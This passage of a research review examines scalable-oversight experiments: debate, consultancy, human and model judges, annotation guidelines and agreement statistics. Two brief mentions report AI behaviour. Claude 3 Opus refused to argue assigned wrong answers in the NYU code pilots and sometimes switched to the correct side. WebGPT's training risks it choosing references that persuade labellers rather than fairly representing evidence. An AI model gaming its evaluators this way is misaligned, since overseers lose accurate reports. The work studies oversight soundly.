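But 73% is an upper limit, because the staff had looked for doubtful claims only among the wrong verdicts. A check like that can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. Some of the 28 "correct" verdicts may have matched doubtful reference answers. For a fair check, reviewers would have to examine the claims behind both correct and wrong verdicts without knowing how the judges had voted.

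Systematic errors in the reference answers can reverse an effect as well as shrink it. If the expert and most judges misread the same sentence, an argument that exposes the misreading lowers the judges' measured accuracy. A similar problem can occur even with computer code, where automatic tests supply the reference answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran debates on a collection of programming tasks, and the arguments exposed mismatches between the task instructions and the tests. They used the transcripts to build a corrected version of the collection.

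### The NYU code debates

A larger sample can't fix an experiment that fails to create the situation it is meant to study. A research group at New York University (NYU) wanted a wider gap between judges and debaters than hiding a text from the judges creates, so it asked people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains why the group dropped the project after two pilots.

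Each question showed a short program, an input and two possible outputs. Language models argued about which one was correct, and the judges could search the web. Both pilots used the same five judges, who had worked on an earlier debate experiment.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model arguing | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Questions | 4 easier ones | 4 harder ones |
| Correct after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
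| Correct after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average credence in the right answer after debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average credence in the right answer after consultancy | 82% | 70% |

Consultancy did better both times, but this is very weak evidence that it is the better method. In the first pilot, both wrong verdicts were on the same question, and two errors placed at random among 20 judgments would fall in the same condition 47% of the time.

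The judges' explanations show that they reached their decisions in different ways. One judge worked through the program by hand, and several looked for contradictions. One trusted a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question, while another decided that a consultant was lying because it would not explain its claims further. People who rely on such different cues could easily disagree about the same transcript. The cues may also be unreliable, since even models arguing for the correct answer often contradicted themselves. The judges rarely used the search engine, and some searched for a variable name, not realising that it had no meaning outside that program.

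The judges were not the main reason the design failed. The group used consultancy partly to check its setup, because a dishonest consultant should often win if the model understands far more than the judge. No dishonest consultant won. The published averages imply that five of the ten consultants in the first pilot and only two in the second argued for the wrong answer. They also imply that the one wrong verdict after a consultancy came when the consultant was telling the truth.

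On easy questions, GPT-4 Turbo's arguments for wrong answers were too vague to fool the judges. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone, and sometimes switched to arguing for the correct answer. On harder questions it argued for wrong answers more readily, but it also made more mistakes when arguing for the right ones. Judges were 90% to 100% accurate after consultancy, so debate had almost no room to do better. The postmortem rightly does not count the pilots as evidence against debate.

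The group considered using a language model as the judge, to help train the debaters or to test whether a new prompt worked. But a model good enough to judge well could probably answer the question itself, so it would have to imitate an intelligent person who knows nothing about programming.

### Language models as stand-in judges

Other researchers have accepted that difficulty because models are much cheaper than people. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge arguments by a stronger one on nine tasks of 128 questions each, which took about five million calls to the models. Using models as judges let them repeat the comparison with shorter debates, with worked examples for the judge and with the answers in a different order. Few of these changes mattered much. A study with human judges would have needed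 a new sample of judgments for each change.

Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, however, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text-only tasks where judges had this access, the effect varied by judge. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, Gemma 7B did worse, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. The experiment used five million calls to measure each judge's performance precisely, but it tested only four judges.

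The 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues has the same imbalance with newer models. A judge model decides whether a proposed solution to one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles is correct. In the consultancy condition, the model that wrote the solution also defends it, and in the debate condition, a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The researchers score judges on how well they identify both correct and incorrect solutions. Plain accuracy can be misleadingly high for a judge that approves nearly everything, a problem that AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* also describes.

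Debate raised this score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points for three pairs of debater and judge, but made almost no difference for the other two (+1.4 and −0.2 points). The researchers calculated that they would probably have detected gains of 3.3 and 4.6 points for these pairs, so they claim only that debate did not help by more than about three to five points. This is a better way to report a null result than saying that debate had no effect.

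The average gain over the five pairs is nine points, but treating the pairs as a sample of possible pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 19. More programming problems would hardly narrow this interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between pairs. The researchers warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

They also gave the same transcripts to a stronger judge model. For one pair, this cut the gain from debate from 14.0 points to 3.3. Keeping the original judge but simplifying its instructions cut the gain to 7.3. In both cases, the score for debate barely changed and the score for consultancy rose. The 14-point gain was therefore specific to one judge with one set of instructions.

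In earlier work, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 revision of later findings, they and Goyal say that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. This fits their data, but they have tested few judges on either side of that level.

Results from model judges don't show how people would judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved the judgments of people but not those of weaker models, so replacing people with models can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Running one model a hundred times measures how consistent it is with itself, whereas Ought's method was brittle because different people disagreed. Using several models may not help much if they make the same mistakes. AICET found that a majority vote among models was only marginally better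 at catching invalid outputs.

Researchers can test whether a model is a reasonable substitute for human judges. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test in which at least three people label 50 to 100 items. For each person, they compare how well the model and that person agree with the remaining people. The model passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons, after an allowance for its lower cost. On nine of the ten datasets they tried, at least one of six models passed.

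This test suits oversight experiments because it measures agreement with people rather than accuracy, and a good stand-in for a lay judge should be fooled by the arguments that fool lay judges. But the test is easier to pass when people disagree widely, because each person's judgment then poorly predicts the others'. A model can also match the typical opinion without reproducing the spread around it. It would also have to pass separately for debate and for consultancy, since a model that responds to one-sided arguments as people do may not respond to debates as they do.

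### What to fix in advance and what to report

Experimenters should choose the rule for combining judgments in advance, because if they try many rules, one may score well by luck. If 20 unrelated rules that can't tell true claims from false ones are tried on 49 claims, about half of them true, there is a 58% chance that at least one will reach an accuracy of 63% or more. There is a 9% chance that at least one will reach 69%, the accuracy of Ought's best rule at depth 2. Ought searched many more than 20 rules, though most of them were similar to one another. Experimenters who can't choose a rule in advance should at least test it on claims that they didn't use to choose it.

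Experimenters should also fix in advance the number of judgments per step, which Ought did not do, and the grounds for excluding judges. Recchia and colleagues announced beforehand that they would replace anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three of the comprehension questions wrong. Experimenters who choose the grounds afterwards can easily drop the judges who spoil a result. The NYU pilots suggest also deciding early how often a dishonest consultant has to win before the setup counts as a fair test.

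Results also depend on how success is measured. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that judges who believed whatever answer a model chose would score very well today, because current models mostly choose correct answers. They propose measuring how much more a model gains by arguing for the truth than by lying. If a judge gives 80% credence to the answer a truthful model argues for and 60% to the answer a lying model argues for, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29.

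Disagreement also makes this measure depend on whether the credences or the scores are averaged. Suppose two judges both give the truthful model 80%, but one gives the lying model 95% and the other gives it 25%. The lying model's average credence is 60%, so averaging the credences first gives a score of 0.29. Calculating a score for each judge and then averaging the scores gives 0.50.

Experimenters should report both raw and chance-corrected agreement for each condition, because accuracy alone does not show whether the judges split on many questions or agreed on wrong answers.

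Judges' scores can vary widely even when the judges are equally accurate. If every judge has a true accuracy of 65% and answers ten questions, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 15 points by chance alone. If their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 15 points, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 21. A report should therefore give the estimated correlation, not just the range of scores, so that the next team can calculate whether it needs 353 judgments or 670. Publishing every judgment with an anonymous label for the judge, the claim and the condition would let others estimate the correlation themselves.

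Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same question, so a fixed number of judgments covers fewer questions. If experimenters can collect 600 judgments, judging 600 questions once usually gives a better estimate of average accuracy than judging 200 questions three times. They can compromise by giving most questions to one judge and a random sample of perhaps 50 to several. That sample would be large enough to reveal disagreement on the scale that surprised Ought, though it would be too small to settle which protocol is better.

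## Clearer guidelines for judges

Different guidelines were one of the three remedies Ought proposed but never tried. They are probably the easiest to test, because the claims, quotations and judges can all stay the same. How much they help depends on why the judges disagree.

### What guidelines can and cannot change

Clearer guidelines help most when judges are answering different questions. Some of Ought's judges may have accepted a root claim if it was a good guess, while others wanted the subclaims to establish it. One instruction could resolve this: "Give a high credence only if the subclaims state or directly imply the claim." Telling judges to accept good guesses would reduce disagreement just as well, as long as everyone did so.

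Judges also need to know how much proof to demand. *QA Judgments*, a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, describes an evaluation in which question-answering systems had to support each answer with a document. Some answers were right, but their documents did not support them. Strict scoring counted these answers as wrong, and lenient scoring counted them as correct. If each judge had chosen between these standards, two judges who read a document the same way could have given opposite verdicts.

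Guidelines can also define the numbers on a credence scale. For example, 50% could mean that the evidence favours neither side, and 90% that the judge expects to be wrong about one in ten of the claims given that rating. This may reduce disagreement between judges who hold the same belief but use the scale differently, though it will not change the credence of a judge who really is more sceptical.

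Clearer guidelines cannot give judges facts they lack. Ought's judges could not have learned from any guideline that one of the supposed high-school activists was a college graduate. Ought could have instructed them to answer 50% whenever the quotations fit two readings. The judges would then have agreed that the evidence was unclear, which would have been an improvement, but they still would not have known whether the claim was true.

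Shared errors are even harder to address with guidelines, because the person writing the guidelines has to know about them. Once Ought's staff had noticed the gap in the argument about the film banned in China, they could have written a rule to catch similar gaps, but they could not have written one for errors that they also made.

### Prescribing one reading or inviting many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view for everyone to apply, as when a social media company wants its moderators to enforce its policy. Under descriptive guidelines, people give their own views, as in a survey. The researchers consider neither kind better in general, but they think a team should choose one deliberately. If it doesn't, its labels neither follow one standard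 consistently nor show what different people believe.

The choice also affects what disagreement means. Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that they were inadequate, so the team has something to correct. Under descriptive guidelines, it may reflect a real difference of opinion or a careless mistake.

To compare the two approaches, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition.

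| Group | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Pairs of people in the control group disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, compared with 6.3% in the prescriptive group. Differences in how often people used each label cannot explain this gap, because the figures imply similar chance agreement in all three groups, between about 67% and 71%. The control group, who were asked to apply criteria and given a brief definition, agreed no more than the people asked for their feelings, so the detail in the guidelines must have made the difference. The experiment does not show whether the explanations, the examples or other details mattered.

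It also doesn't measure accuracy. A post counts as hateful under a policy if the policy covers it, so people who apply the policy correctly are right by definition. But whether the activists in a film are in high school doesn't depend on the guidelines. An oversight team can therefore specify what counts as support and how to use the scale. Judges must still decide for themselves whether the evidence meets that standard, because they would add nothing if the guidelines also settled the verdict.

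Even detailed guidelines leave gaps. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of guidelines in 2021, but Röttger and colleagues expect any set to miss some cases, which people then have to decide by personal judgment. Röttger and colleagues also warn that biases can persist where the guidelines are explicit.

Teams can find the gaps more easily if they know which rule each judge applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually record only a label, and proposes that they also record the guideline behind it. If two judges disagree and cite the same rule, the rule is probably ambiguous. If they cite different rules, the team has to decide which takes precedence. If neither can cite a rule, the guidelines have a gap. Such records would have quickly exposed the annotator who thought that a more precise sentence always claims more, since the instructions contained no rule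 about it.

### The WebGPT procedure

OpenAI needed clear guidelines for the people who compared pairs of answers to help train WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions in about a paragraph, with references. Checking the facts in such answers from scratch can take expertise, even with a search engine. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) therefore asked labellers whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, instead of whether it was true. Labellers did not have to do their own research.

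The full procedure for comparing two answers had seven steps:

1. Read the question and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references are.
4. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim in the answer is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
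7. Choose the more useful answer overall, or call them equally good.

For the last step, the labellers used their own judgment but had a rough order of priorities. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. Additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material came after that.

Each of the roughly 21,500 comparisons took about ten minutes, or about 3,600 hours in total. Two labellers agreed 73% of the time, and a labeller and a researcher agreed 74% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called the answers equal. Guessing would produce at least 50% on this measure, so chance-corrected agreement between labellers was at most about 0.46. The labellers were mostly well-educated contractors with detailed instructions and a training video, which suggests that comparing whole answers remains difficult even with a careful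 procedure.

However, the 73% may not reflect the whole procedure, because for most of the project labellers could skip everything except the final choice in 90% of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues also did not report a control group that worked without the procedure, so we cannot tell from this figure how much the procedure helped.

OpenAI acknowledged that checking whether claims are supported raises new questions, including what makes a source reliable and which claims are too obvious to need one. Nakano and colleagues made difficult decisions on these questions and did not expect everyone to agree. They also warned that their procedure encourages a model to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if these do not fairly represent the evidence. They illustrated a failure with an answer in which WebGPT stated that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

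In another part of the project, the researchers compared WebGPT's answers with popular answers from the discussion site Reddit. They used much shorter instructions for this comparison because they worried that their detailed criteria would not match what ordinary users care about, and they hired new contractors who had not seen the long version. Even the short instructions needed rules for awkward cases. Under one rule, judges had to count an answer as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so "Barack Obama" was a valid answer to a question about the current US president. The rule is sensible when nobody knows when a question was asked, but it means that judges who followed it carefully would all have accepted an answer that was false when they read it.

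### Hilton's request

Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's developers, later asked other researchers to design better procedures for scoring the factual accuracy of a text. He set three requirements. People must be able to carry out the procedure. Different people who follow it should reach the same score, apart from a minimal number of unavoidable judgment calls. Choosing texts with high scores should lead to good outcomes compared with other procedures. He saw WebGPT's procedure as one practical solution, but said its developers had offered little justification for it.

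Hilton wanted the procedure to be unambiguous because inconsistent labels make it harder to train a model and to check the labellers' work. He called the research a gamble, because many procedures might be good enough to avoid the worst outcomes. He also thought people with different political views might come to trust a clear procedure, and gave Wikipedia as evidence that clear rules can increase trust.

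His second and third requirements can conflict. The easiest way to get the same score from everyone is to replace the difficult question of whether a claim is true with an easier one, such as whether a reputable source states it. The scores then lead to good outcomes only when the two questions have the same answer.

### How Dunn defeated four procedures

Dunn took up Hilton's request in 2022, during a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, and reported the work in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*. Dunn first tried the WebGPT procedure and found that in many cases it was ambiguous or gave a misleading result. Dunn's new procedures did not accept common knowledge as support, because people disagree too much about what it includes and are often wrong about it.

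Dunn wanted above all to avoid accepting false claims, even if that meant rejecting many true ones. Dunn's procedures for judges drew on guides for fact-checkers and reference librarians, Wikipedia's rules and interviews with librarians. The first procedure required one reputable source for each claim. The second set a higher standard for what counted as reputable, and the third required several reputable sources. The fourth also required the judge to find another reputable source independently. Dunn then looked for false claims that would pass, and found at least one for every procedure.

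The claim that passed the fourth was "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition", meaning paranormal knowledge of future events. Dunn found direct or indirect support for it in a specialist dictionary, a news article by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics at respectable institutions. A judge who looked for another source would probably have found more support for the claim. Most of the top search results for "precognition" supported it, perhaps because believers use the word more often than sceptics do.

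Suppose ten judges assess this claim without a procedure, and eight correctly reject it because it contradicts what they know about physics. Two randomly chosen judges agree 64% of the time. If all ten then follow the fourth procedure and accept the claim, agreement rises to 100%, but all ten are wrong. Anyone who measured only agreement would conclude that the procedure had worked.

These tests show that such failures exist but not how common they are, because Dunn constructed the examples, had no panel of judges and measured no error rates. Dunn also counted a source as support whenever someone could reasonably read it that way, because a contractor unfamiliar with the subject might do so. A rule that the source must state its conclusion at least as strongly as the claim does might have stopped this example, since an article can report positive findings without calling them conclusive.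 But it would not stop a more careful version. Dunn notes that studies pooling the results of precognition experiments have generally found small positive effects, so a model could truthfully report that several such studies support precognition and leave readers with much the same false belief.

Dunn still recommended several sources and an additional check for evaluating current models, where the aim is to reduce errors. For debate, which needs extremely reliable final judgments, Dunn considered the precognition example a serious problem. One example that its author built by hand is weak evidence of how debate would perform, especially since nobody in the test argued the other side, but it does show that a judge can follow a strict procedure correctly and still accept a claim that contradicts well-established science.

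### A detailed codebook that did not produce agreement

Detailed guidelines do not always produce agreement either. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes an astronomy pilot meant to test whether AI systems can propose good research questions. The systems proposed questions based on papers published before a cutoff date. Raters then read abstracts of later papers and chose one of four labels for each question: astronomers had answered it, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or not addressed it. The raters also chose one of five labels for what had happened to the question's premise.

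Two human raters independently labelled 90 questions without knowing which system had written them. One was a professional annotation team, and the other was a non-expert who was first author of one of the submissions under test. Although the codebook gave them worked examples and decision procedures to follow in order, they chose the same label only 41% to 44% of the time, and kappa was 0.17 for both sets of labels. With 90 questions, the 95% confidence interval for that kappa is about 0.02 to 0.32, so agreement was poor even at the upper end.

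Mao thinks the two raters differed partly in how much evidence they needed to consider a question "substantially resolved", a standard that the codebook "failed to pin down". The non-expert labelled nine questions "not addressed" and the professional team labelled 24 that way. (Mao also writes that the non-expert considered far more questions answered, but appears to give 33 for both.) Mao's explanation is plausible, but two raters are too few to test it. They also differed in expertise, so they might have disagreed about what an abstract meant even with a precise standard.

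Mao plans to fix the codebook by using fewer labels and defining them by conditions a rater can check. For example, the codebook could replace "substantially answers the question" with "a later paper measures the quantity named in the question and states a conclusion about it". Mao also wants people to show measured agreement on the labels before anyone uses them to score a human or model judge. Otherwise a team might rely on agreement between models, which can be much higher. Two recent models from different developers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60 on the same questions, but with the professional team at only 0.21.

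Small changes in wording can matter as well. When Mao ran one model judge again with identical instructions, its new labels for the questions matched the old ones with a kappa of 0.91 to 0.95. Kappa was 0.68 when Mao rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, and 0.57 when Mao replaced the names of the labels with neutral codes but kept the definitions. The model evidently relied on what a name such as "partially addressed" suggested as well as on its definition. People may do the same, so a team that revises its guidelines should test the names of the labels along with the rules.

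### What coarser labels and stricter rules cost

Using fewer labels can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disputes an answer. Annotators labelled whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. Two human experts who labelled the same 100 responses agreed with a kappa of 0.54. When the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced", kappa rose to 0.67. Merging the labels also raised kappa between a model judge and one of the experts, measured on 320 responses, from 0.52 to 0.67.

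The experts had mostly disagreed about how far a chatbot had revised its claim, not about whether it had given it up. The merged labels no longer record the degree of revision. In the full set of 32,340 responses, the model judge labelled 65.0% as maintained, 18.4% as modified, 15.1% as abandoned and 1.5% as replaced. Entropy, the standard measure of information, falls from 1.36 bits per response with four labels to 0.65 with the two merged ones, so merging discards about half the information. Some of what is lost is noise, since the experts could not agree on it, but some would help a researcher measure how often chatbots soften a correct answer under pressure.

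Alnasser and colleagues could report both versions because they collected the fine labels first and merged them later. This order is usually better, because nobody can recover a distinction annotators never recorded. Similarly, the NIST evaluation's separate label for unsupported answers allowed strict and lenient scoring of the same judgments. Fine labels take more time, though, and the extra detail isn't always useful. Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better" for training, and found that also training the model to predict some of the other ratings did not make it significantly more accurate at predicting people's choices.

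Merging labels increases agreement when it puts the labels that people confuse into the same category. It can reduce agreement when the new boundary separates those labels, for example when a threshold turns two similar credences into opposite verdicts.

A stricter standard of proof has a different drawback. It can make judges less accurate even as they agree more. Suppose a team has 100 true and 100 false claims. When judges decide for themselves whether the evidence is good enough, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If the team then tells them to accept a claim only when a quotation states it outright, all judges accept the same 20 true claims and the same two false ones. They now agree on every claim, but each is right only 59% of the time.

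| | Judges decide for themselves | Quotation must state the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between two judges | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy of one judge | 70% | 59% |
| Accuracy of a seven-judge majority | 87% | 59% |
| Precision of a seven-judge majority | 87% | 91% |
| Recall of a seven-judge majority | 87% | 20% |

The strict rule produces perfect agreement but rejects four fifths of the true claims, and extra judges no longer help because they all make the same mistakes. A developer who cares only about precision might still prefer it because it raises precision by four percentage points. In a real experiment the judges' errors would be somewhat correlated, so the majority would score below 87%. Even so, a rise in kappa is not enough to justify a change in guidelines. The team also needs to check accuracy, precision and recall on claims with known answers.

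### Training and testing the judges

Guidelines work only if judges understand and remember them, so many teams train their judges or select them with a test. Prospective WebGPT contractors did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller to monitor agreement. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators had passed a screening test and received detailed feedback, but still often disagreed. Neither project reported a comparison with untrained or unselected judges, so their agreement figures do not show what effect the training or tests had.

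A qualification test must be long enough to measure ability reliably. Suppose candidates are right 65% of the time on average and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A candidate who scores 20 points above average on a ten-claim test is probably only about 10 points better than average, because the high score is partly luck. With the same score on a test of 42 claims, the length of Metropolitansky and Larson's, the candidate would probably be about 16 points better.

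If a test's answer key reflects the researchers' opinions, the test selects people who think as the researchers do. These people will agree with one another more often, partly because the test has excluded those who would have disagreed, and they may also share the researchers' mistakes. Dunn suggested screening or training judges with particularly hard cases that have known answers, but did not try this. Claims like the one about precognition would suit such a test, because they would show whether a candidate can recognise a false claim that reputable sources appear to support.

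An experimenter could test these measures by randomly assigning judges to four groups. The first would get the existing instructions, the second would also get a stated standard of proof, the third would get the standard and worked examples, and the fourth would get all of this plus feedback on practice claims. All groups would then judge the same new claims. Röttger and colleagues needed only 60 people to detect their difference in agreement because it was so large. Detecting an improvement in accuracy of a few percentage points would probably take many more people.

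## More kinds of evidence and argument

Ought's other two remedies, more varied types of argument and evidence and larger trees, could give judges information that no guideline can supply.

### Why short quotations mislead

A short quotation can mislead when it holds most of the evidence for a claim and the evidence against the claim is spread over the rest of the text. Suppose the line about "slumming brats" leaves a judge 60% sure that the activists in the film are in high school. Five remarks elsewhere in the review suggest that they are adults, but each is only 1.7 times as likely to appear if they are adults as if they are in high school. If the remarks are independent evidence, all five together lower the judge's confidence to just under 10%, while one alone lowers it only to 47%. A second expert who has room to quote only one remark therefore leaves the judge almost undecided, even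 though the judge has weighed the quoted evidence correctly.

If rebuttals could be claims, the second expert could write "The activists are adults" and support this with five subclaims, such as "One of them has graduated from college". The judge would read five short sentences instead of five passages, and other judges would check each sentence against its quotation. A claim can also point out that something is missing, such as a statement of what the reviewer of the banned film was glad about. For each of the nine false claims its judges had accepted, Ought listed at least one cause that such rebuttals might address.

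If judges had to assume that a rebuttal was true, as they did with subclaims, a dishonest expert could defeat any argument by inventing an objection. Other judges would therefore have to check the rebuttal, and the first expert would need a chance to answer it. Each answer would add steps on which judges can disagree.

Larger trees are meant for evidence that is persuasive only when taken together. Ought's example is a review of a film about a woman called Ruth. One paragraph describes what she puts up with, including a racist at the nursing home where she works and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. No single sentence is strong evidence of the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. A larger tree could give each incident its own subclaim and quotation. But someone would still have to judge whether a critic who describes these scenes in this way likes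 the film, and would have to do so from a list of incidents without the critic's tone.

### Adding arguments to quotations

Ought did not test these changes, but several later experiments gave judges arguments as well as quotations. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, measured the effect of each separately. They recruited 194 judges on Mechanical Turk to choose between two answers to questions about stories, most around 5,000 words long. In every condition, the judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. In one condition they also saw quotations that human writers had picked to support each answer, and in another, the quotations and a short written argument for each answer. Judges could click on a quotation to see it in the story, with the context that Ought's judges lacked.

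The researchers report accuracy for three groups of questions, grouped by how they chose the wrong answer. With only the story, judges answered 62.5% to 70.2% of the questions correctly, depending on the group. Adding quotations raised accuracy to 72.3% to 74.0%. When judges were also given arguments, accuracy was 67.7% to 71.7%, so the arguments brought no further gain.

Judges' performance varied a great deal. Those who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.43, so part of the variation came from lasting differences in ability. Each extra quotation made judges 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, and every ten extra words of argument added 1.2 points. Yet the arguments for correct answers were not significantly longer than those for wrong ones, so giving debaters more room for evidence may also let them win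 simply by quoting and writing more.

The arguments may not have helped because neither responded to the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument to each. They tried out 32 judges, kept the better 16 and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. The judges answered 74.8% of the questions correctly with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. These differences were not statistically significant.

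Judges could also abstain. When the researchers changed the payments to reward abstaining unless a judge was at least 75% sure, judges answered wrongly 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. These figures describe good readers, because the researchers selected the better half of the judges. That selection probably also removed some of the variation between judges.

Some of the questions may have had no clear answer. The researchers noticed that questions of interpretation, such as those about a story's mood, were to some extent debatable, and that the arguments for the two answers were more evenly matched. Better rebuttals would not necessarily lead judges to agree on such questions, because both sides may have a reasonable case.

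### When judges cannot see the text

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from their judges, and an opponent did help in their experiment. When humans made the arguments, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Nineteen people took part as both debaters and judges. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per round, only slightly more than Ought had allowed, and together the two could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story in a round. But the judge could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they thought worthwhile, which gave the debaters time to supply context that an earlier quotation had left out.

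The researchers scored judges by

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is 90% sure, and right to be, can expect to lose 0.47 points through uncertainty. Another round that settled the question would therefore be worth about nine times its cost. Even so, in 33% of the wrong verdicts the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning.

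In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A debater can correct a misleading quotation only if they notice what is wrong with it. In consultancies, where nobody rebutted the consultant, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

These results are compatible with those of 2022 because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments and quotations with quotations alone. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and did not test quotations without arguments. Their ten-point gain shows the value of an opponent, but not that judges do better with arguments than with well-chosen quotations.

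In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy using language models as the advisers, and debate again did better. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. We would expect this from the problem with quotations, since a more skilful adviser is better at finding misleading lines and nobody is there to correct them.

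An opponent may help mainly by ensuring that the judge hears both sides, whether or not the two sides reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with a language model as the judge. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate argument for each answer, and neither consultant responds to the other. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate therefore improved on a single consultant by nine points in both cases, and hearing both sides accounts for nearly all of that gain on easier questions and about three fifths of it on harder ones. The judge was also equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

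Rebuttals as claims may therefore matter less than Ought expected, although results from a model judge may not apply to people. The results from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence of how well current AI systems argue. Carro and colleagues did find a gain from debate with human judges in a 2026 experiment that used a much newer model and no hidden text.

### Letting judges do their own research

If a quotation leaves out too much, judges could look for the missing evidence themselves. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 UK freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions from GPT-4 to guide them in checking its answer.

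Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were on average no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer they were shown.

Accuracy varied little between participants, with a standard deviation of six percentage points in the group with guidance and four in the other. Chance alone could produce a standard deviation of about six points on a 48-question test, even if everyone were equally good. Questions varied much more than participants did, with standard deviations in log odds of 0.85 and 0.29 in the researchers' statistical model. Shared reliance on GPT-4 could explain this, and the low variation between judges would then be a sign of shared error. If everyone had simply accepted GPT-4's answers, they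 would all have scored 75% and made the same 12 mistakes.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many treated a failure to find contradictory information as confirmation. One wrote that they "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer".

Finding no contradiction is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the search was more likely to expose a wrong one. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of an answer, and their research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If they find nothing, they should become 79% sure. But if the answer is wrong, one in five such participants will find the contradiction and drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 63%. The rise in average confidence therefore suggests that participants overestimated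 how much their searches would reveal. Experts who reviewed GPT-4's guidance on the 12 questions it had answered wrongly thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Arguments for both answers reduced this reliance in the researchers' preliminary experiment, but did not improve overall accuracy. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after talking to it, but the group that had read arguments for both sides moved less. The average shift would have taken someone who started at 50% to about 74% with the arguments and about 83% without them. In an exploratory analysis, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong. However, their overall Brier score, which is the average squared difference between credences and the truth, was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others.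 Arguments for both sides may help people resist wrong answers but also make them doubt correct ones.

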